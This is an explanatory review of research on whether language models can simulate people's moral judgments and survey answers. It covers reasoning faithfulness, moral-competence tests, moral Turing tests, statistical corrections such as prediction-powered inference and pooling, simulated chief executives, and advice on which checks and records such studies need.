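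A model's written reasoning can still change its decision, especially a close one, even if it leaves out other influences. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in steps. The researchers inserted a model's second-choice action into its unfinished reasoning and then forced a decision. The model switched to the inserted action every time if its original choice had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more.

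The same kind of edit works for moral stories. If the model explains that Maya was wrong because she broke a promise, the researcher can remove the promise from the story. In the invented table, this raises the model's rating by 0.8 points, while changing the story so that the plants survive raises it by 1.6. An explanation that mentioned only the promise would leave out the larger influence. Ratings are better than yes-or-no verdicts for this test because an act can still be wrong for a second reason after the first is removed.

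People misreport their reasons as well. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't tell what caused their own judgments. A simulation of survey comments should therefore match the reasons people would write, whether or not those reasons caused their judgments.

### Whether the reasons are good ones

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, 52 of which compared models' answers with a reference standard. The task included justifications in 33 papers, and 27 papers assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the justifications had led to the verdicts.

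Snoswell and colleagues argue that matching verdicts can't establish moral competence. Reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, so a majority's answer isn't a standard of correctness. Most test scenarios also point out the morally relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to identify them. The researchers would instead look for verdicts within a reasonable range, adequate reasons for those verdicts, consistency across similar cases, and mistakes that a reasonable person could make.

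Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, support the argument with a comparison to maths. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their errors, so its success wouldn't show that it could do maths. This is a strong objection to treating fidelity as proof that a model gives sound moral advice, but not to using a model to forecast survey results, because those forecasts should include people's errors.

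Kilov and colleagues also tested the quality of models' reasons by having raters compare pairs of answers. On 12 published stories, raters judged none of the six models significantly worse than non-expert people on any of five skills. GPT-4o's answers had about a 58% chance of beating the human ones at identifying what mattered morally. On 12 new stories that mixed relevant and irrelevant details, three of the models were significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers had about a 41% chance of beating the human ones.

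The new stories may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the human answers and the raters changed too. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each story but used the first answer each model gave. Professional philosophers' answers did no better than other people's, so either expertise adds little to answers about such stories or the raters couldn't recognize it.

Seth Lazar, who co-wrote both of these papers, has since defended a more optimistic view. *MoReBench* had scored models' answers against criteria written by experts. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that an answer can omit a consideration the model knows about, so they had models write the criteria instead. The lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%.

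The new test hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones, though. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lists are good evidence that models know which considerations usually come up, but weaker evidence that they can weigh those considerations in a particular case.

### Why readers' preferences don't show fidelity

In a moral Turing test, readers see moral answers from people and models and try to tell which is which, or choose the better one. Seven of the 69 papers in the survey used a version of this test. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two old OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the model was text-davinci-002 and 71% when it was the newer text-davinci-003.

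In dilemmas about directly harming someone, such as the footbridge case, readers agreed more with text-davinci-003's answers than with people's. But they agreed less with answers they believed came from a model, whether or not a model had written them. Garcia and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people rated models' moral answers above human ones.

The preference may partly concern the verdicts rather than the reasons. The agreement score combined agreement with the yes-or-no answer and with the justification, and text-davinci-003 rejected direct harm more often than people did. Style also matters, since readers found text-davinci-002's answers harder to identify after the researchers had another model shorten them and add typing errors.

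If a simulation were perfect, readers would identify the source only half the time and would like the model's and people's answers equally. If readers consistently prefer the model's reasons, they have found a difference from people's reasons, so even a clear preference is not evidence of fidelity. That difference is an error in a simulation, though someone seeking advice may welcome it.

### Collecting comparable reasons

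The following procedure combines the shared form used by Machidon and colleagues with the edits that reveal what moves a verdict:

1. Have a pilot group of people explain their verdicts in their own words, and build a list of about ten reasons from what they write. A list written by a model may favour the reasons that models give. Define each reason with an example, and tell respondents what to do when two apply, as with the stolen car.
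2. Give people and models the same form. Ask for a rating, then have respondents divide 100 points among the reasons that mattered. Shuffle the list for each respondent, since models may favour an option because of its position.
3. Ask the model for a prediction as well: "Of 100 adults who say this is wrong, how many would give each of these as their main reason?" Compare this answer with people's separately from the model's own reasons.
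4. Report the overlap between two people, between a person and the model, and between two runs of the model. Compare the totals for each reason too, and use two random halves of the human sample to show how much those totals vary by chance.
5. If the study needs written explanations, set the same word limit for everyone. Have people who don't know the source sort the explanations into the listed reasons.
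6. For the two or three most common reasons, write versions of the story without each one, as with Maya's promise and the dead plants. Collect ratings from new participants and from the model, and compare how much each change moves them. This works even if neither the people nor the model can say what moved them.

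## Deciding what a simulation can be used for

Most researchers who argue about simulated respondents agree that a model can help prepare a study, but they disagree about whether its answers can count as data.

### The case for using models and the case against

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues proposed using models for particular topics, tasks, samples and stages of research. They expected a model to do best where obvious features of a situation drive people's judgments, such as whether someone meant to cause harm. Psychologists could use it to pilot ideas, to see whether a set of questions forms a reliable scale, and as an extra check after collecting human answers. They expected good general estimates for English speakers in the West, but poor ones for Americans over 65, very religious people, and societies missing from the training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. They also held that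 one model can stand in for only one participant, and that its answers should shift researchers' prior beliefs only slightly.

In later work, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that some of the known failures may come from unsuitable prompts and confusing scenarios rather than from the models.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* advises psychologists not to use models as participants at all. It draws partly on the rewording experiments, but its main argument is that researchers run experiments because they don't know how people will respond, and a model's training data helps least in those situations. It also argues that scientists are responsible for what they publish, so they must be able to check it. Checking a simulated answer requires asking people, whereas researchers can check a suggested survey item by reading it. Schröder and colleagues therefore accept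 models for brainstorming, pilot testing, refining materials and perhaps single, well-validated steps of labelling data.

Whether a simulation is suitable depends heavily on how much the study differs from what the model has learned from. A new story about a broken promise resembles thousands of others in the training data, but a dilemma about a technology that nobody has written about does not. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this difference, so supporters and critics of simulation can each cite examples that suit them.

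In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues offered a mathematical argument against simulating people. As Schröder and colleagues summarize it, no feasible computation can use observations of behaviour alone to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input. A computation is infeasible in this sense if its running time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. Proofs of this kind rest on the widely held but unproved assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. Developers trained today's models in a feasible amount of time, so if the proof holds, these models must fail to respond like people to some inputs.

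The proof doesn't identify those inputs or show how common they are. It also covers the worst case, and human behaviour may follow patterns that are easier to learn. The argument is strong against the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment expressible in words, but weak against a forecast of average ratings for everyday scenarios with a measured error of half a point. Such a forecast requires far less than success on every input.

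Harding and colleagues raise a more practical objection. Even if a model nearly always matched people, researchers would still be unsure whether it would match them in the next study. They would have to collect human answers to find out, and then they could use those answers instead of the model's. This objection is hard to dismiss because nobody knows in advance which study will be the exception. But it assumes that human answers can only be used to check the model's answers or replace them, and statisticians have another way to use them.

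### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few real measurements with many cheap predictions. In a survey, the researcher questions a small group of people and has the model predict each person's answer from a description of that person. The model also predicts answers for a much larger group, whom nobody questions. Then:

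Corrected average = average prediction for the large group + average of (human answer − prediction) in the small group

Suppose 100 people rate a lie on the scale from −4 to +4. Their ratings average −1.9, but the model's predictions for them average −2.3, which is 0.4 too low. If the model's predictions for 10,000 other people average −2.4, the corrected average is −2.4 + 0.4 = −2.0.

The result equals the human average, −1.9, plus the difference between the model's two averages, −2.4 − (−2.3) = −0.1. The general harshness of the model's ratings cancels out, so the result would still be −2.0 if the model rated every act a full point lower. The model adds only an estimate of how the 100 people differ from everyone else, so a model that makes the same prediction for everybody adds nothing, even if that prediction is exactly right.

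The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. Its basic form requires that both groups come from the same population and that the researcher has not tuned the model on the small group's answers. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the shared population matters because the model's bias cancels out when its averages in the two groups estimate the same quantity. If the 100 people are volunteers from a website and the 10,000 descriptions come from a census, the intervals are no longer guaranteed to be valid.

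### What a weak correlation saves

The researcher can also give the predictions less than full weight by multiplying each one by a number w. Write n for the number of people questioned, N for the number of simulated respondents, sₕ and sₘ for the standard deviations of the human answers and the predictions, and r for their correlation across people. The variance formula in Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, then becomes:

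Variance = w²sₘ²/N + (sₕ² − 2wr·sₕsₘ + w²sₘ²)/n

With unlimited simulated answers, the term divided by N vanishes. The best weight is then w = r·sₕ/sₘ, which gives:

Variance = (1 − r²) × sₕ²/n

An estimate from human answers alone has a variance of sₕ²/n. Adding the model's answers multiplies that variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the model's answers and real ones. Llama's persona answers had a correlation of .28, which gives a factor of 0.92, so 100 people plus the model give about the same precision as 108 people alone. That correlation reflects differences between questions as well as between people, so the gain on a single question may be smaller. At r = .10, 100 people plus the model would match 101 people alone. To match 200, r would have to be .71.

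In the example of the lie, if the standard deviation is 1.5 for the human ratings and 1.0 for the predictions, and r is .28, the best weight is 0.42.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people only | −1.90 | ±0.294 |
| Model at full weight | −2.00 | ±0.305 |
| Model at the best weight | −1.94 | ±0.282 |

Giving the 10,000 simulated answers full weight makes the estimate slightly less precise than ignoring them would. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased at any weight fixed in advance, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human answers alone. Researchers usually have to estimate the weight from the small human sample, so they may miss the best value slightly.

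Krsteski and colleagues tried the correction on respondents simulated by four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. They used three American survey questions, about how much people ate in a day, whether their standard of living was better than their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Without correction, the estimates missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

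That result came mainly from the 100 people's answers, because the models' tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.30. Precision is a better measure of the models' contribution, and it improved by as much as adding 1% to 14% more people would have. At full weight, every method lost precision, on average by as much as losing 32% to 43% of the human sample would have. In the diet survey, correcting the overall average reduced the error for six of the seven groups checked but raised it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

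The same approach works for experiments. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) gives a way to calculate how many costly human participants and cheap model predictions to combine. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) applies the correction to group decisions, pairing each simulated group with a real one that had the same task and treatment.

### Counting a model as a few extra people

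Prediction-powered inference does not use the model's accuracy on earlier questions, but a researcher with a record of similar questions can. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, count a model as k respondents if its average squared error equals that of k randomly chosen people. This is the measure by which GPT-5's ratings of moral scenarios were worth about two people.

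One study had 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, estimate what share of a population would choose each answer. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as a survey of 6 to 23 people. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, they were as accurate as a survey of 7 to 49. Part of the improvement over GPT-5 may come from using newer models and prompting them for a prediction instead of their own view. Most of the new polls were about politics, so the figures may not carry over to moral dilemmas.

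The researcher can then combine the model with n real people:

Pooled share = (n × human share + k × model's share) / (n + k)

Suppose 60% of 50 people approve of an act, the model predicts 70%, and its prediction is weighted as 23 responses (k = 23). The pooled share is then (50 × 60 + 23 × 70)/73, or 63%. Over many similar questions, such estimates are about as accurate as asking 73 people. On any single question, however, the model can move the estimate further from the true share. A tenth of the older questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Checking with another model does little to catch these errors, because when the best model was off by more than five points, the runner-up erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

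Pooling adds a fixed number of people to the effective sample size, while prediction-powered inference multiplies it. With k = 23 and r = .28, a sample of 50 people is worth 73 with pooling and 54 with prediction-powered inference. A sample of 1,000 is worth 1,023 with pooling and 1,085 with prediction-powered inference. The values of k and r come from different models and surveys, so these examples illustrate only the general pattern that pooling helps most when the human sample is small.

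Bang and colleagues also found that including the real result for the whole population in the prompt improved estimates for subgroups. For groups such as younger voters or members of a party, it raised the best model's accuracy from the equivalent of surveying 27 members of the group to the equivalent of surveying 163. A researcher with little money should therefore get an accurate result for the whole population before asking a model about subgroups. Men and women both answered close to the overall result, so using that result for each was as accurate as surveying 179 people, compared with 34 for the best model without it. These results come from one American pollster.

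Harding and colleagues' objection fails in principle, because the same human answers can check the model and improve the estimate, but it still has a lot of force in practice. At a correlation of .28, the model saves about eight interviews in a hundred, and the researcher has to prepare thousands of descriptions to achieve that. Pooling can save more, but it requires past questions that resemble the new one. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses past pairs of human and model answers to predict which new questions will be hardest to correct, so a researcher can decide how many people to ask about each question without running a pilot.

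### Simulated chief executives

Chief executives rarely take part in academic studies, which makes them an attractive group to simulate. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) created personas of 181 heads of drug and biotechnology companies. Their evidence is much weaker than their conclusion that the personas approximate human moral judgments and can complement research on real executives.

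They began with 25 executives and an OpenAI model, and built four versions of each persona:

- age, gender, education and career
- the executive's interviews, news coverage and annual report messages
- scores for the five moral foundations, with the demographic facts
- the scores and the texts together.

Text-analysis software had produced the scores from those same texts. Each persona then filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the researchers compared its answers with the software's scores. The version with scores and demographic facts matched most closely, with correlations of .60 to .67 for four foundations and .18 for authority.

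But the prompt had already given the model those scores, so this mainly tests whether it followed instructions. When the model had only the texts, the correlations ranged from −.31 to .35. The model and the software evidently produced different results from the same words, and without answers from the executives, nobody can tell which was more accurate.

For the comparison with people, the researchers gave all 181 personas foundation scores and had them judge six dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In one condition, the model had to use a single foundation score at a time, and in the other it could use all five. They ran each condition five times. The human answers came from a 2015 experiment by Crone and Laham with 307 participants, who were not a sample of executives. The table shows how strongly each foundation correlated with accepting the sacrifice:

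| Foundation | People | Personas, one score at a time | Personas, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −.21 | −.01 | .00 |
| Fairness | −.09 | −.04 | .03 |
| Loyalty | .04 | −.01 | .03 |
| Authority | −.04 | .05 | .01 |
| Purity | −.16 | −.07 | .01 |

People who cared more about harm or purity were less willing to accept the sacrifice, but the personas' moral concerns showed hardly any relation to their judgments. Garzon-Vico and colleagues interpret the results as a weaker version of the human pattern, partly because only the correlation for harm differed significantly from people's. But most of the human correlations were small, so a test on samples of this size could easily miss a difference. Across all the runs, the five foundations together explained 0.3% to 5.1% of the variation in the personas' judgments, while five columns of random numbers would explain about 2.8% on average in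 a sample of 181.

The researchers suggest that the weaker aversion to harm reflects executives' calculating reasoning. They may be right, but a model that ignored its scores would produce the same table. No result could reveal a failure if a match with ordinary people counts as success and a mismatch counts as realism about executives.

For a better test, the researchers could recruit a few dozen current or former executives, give them the same dilemmas, and compare each executive's answers with those of the matching persona. As a control, they could give each persona another executive's scores. If the personas still matched the executives' answers equally well, the scores would be contributing nothing. If no executives agreed to take part, the researchers could test the method on managers they can reach, but applying it to chief executives would still be a guess. Harding and colleagues'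 objection is strongest here because a simulation is hardest to check when the people it represents are the hardest to survey.

### Uses, checks and records

| Use | How far to rely on the model | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unclear items | As a first pass, since people will still see the items later | Have a few people rate the clarity of a random selection, including items the model passed |
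| Forecasting averages | For familiar topics and well-studied populations, with the expected error stated | Measure the error on several dozen similar questions with recent human answers, and compare it with a simple forecast such as the previous survey's result |
| Estimating subgroups | Only with the real overall result in the prompt | Question some members of each group, and check the differences between groups as well as their averages |
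| Testing a new theory | For refining hypotheses and materials, not for the test itself | Write down the model's prediction, then run the experiment on people |
| Replacing a sample | Not on current evidence, though a model can make a small sample go slightly further | Question a random sample from the same population, correct the simulated answers, and report the interval |

Using a simulation to test a theory is risky because the model's training data may include papers that propose that theory or a similar one. The model can then produce the predicted effect whether or not people show it.

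Schröder and colleagues recommend keeping a precise record of every prompt, model version and setting. For moral judgments, a useful record would include:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs, since a provider can change what a product name refers to
- the full prompt, with the system prompt, any examples, the persona descriptions and the order of the answer options
- the temperature, the reasoning setting and the tokens it used, whether the model could search the web, and the number of runs
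- every raw answer, including refusals and unusable ones, with the rule for leaving any out
- who the human participants were, how and when the researchers recruited them, and when their answers became public
- for a corrected estimate, the number of people, the correlation and the weight.

The raw answers matter most in the long run. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody else can run the prompts on it again.
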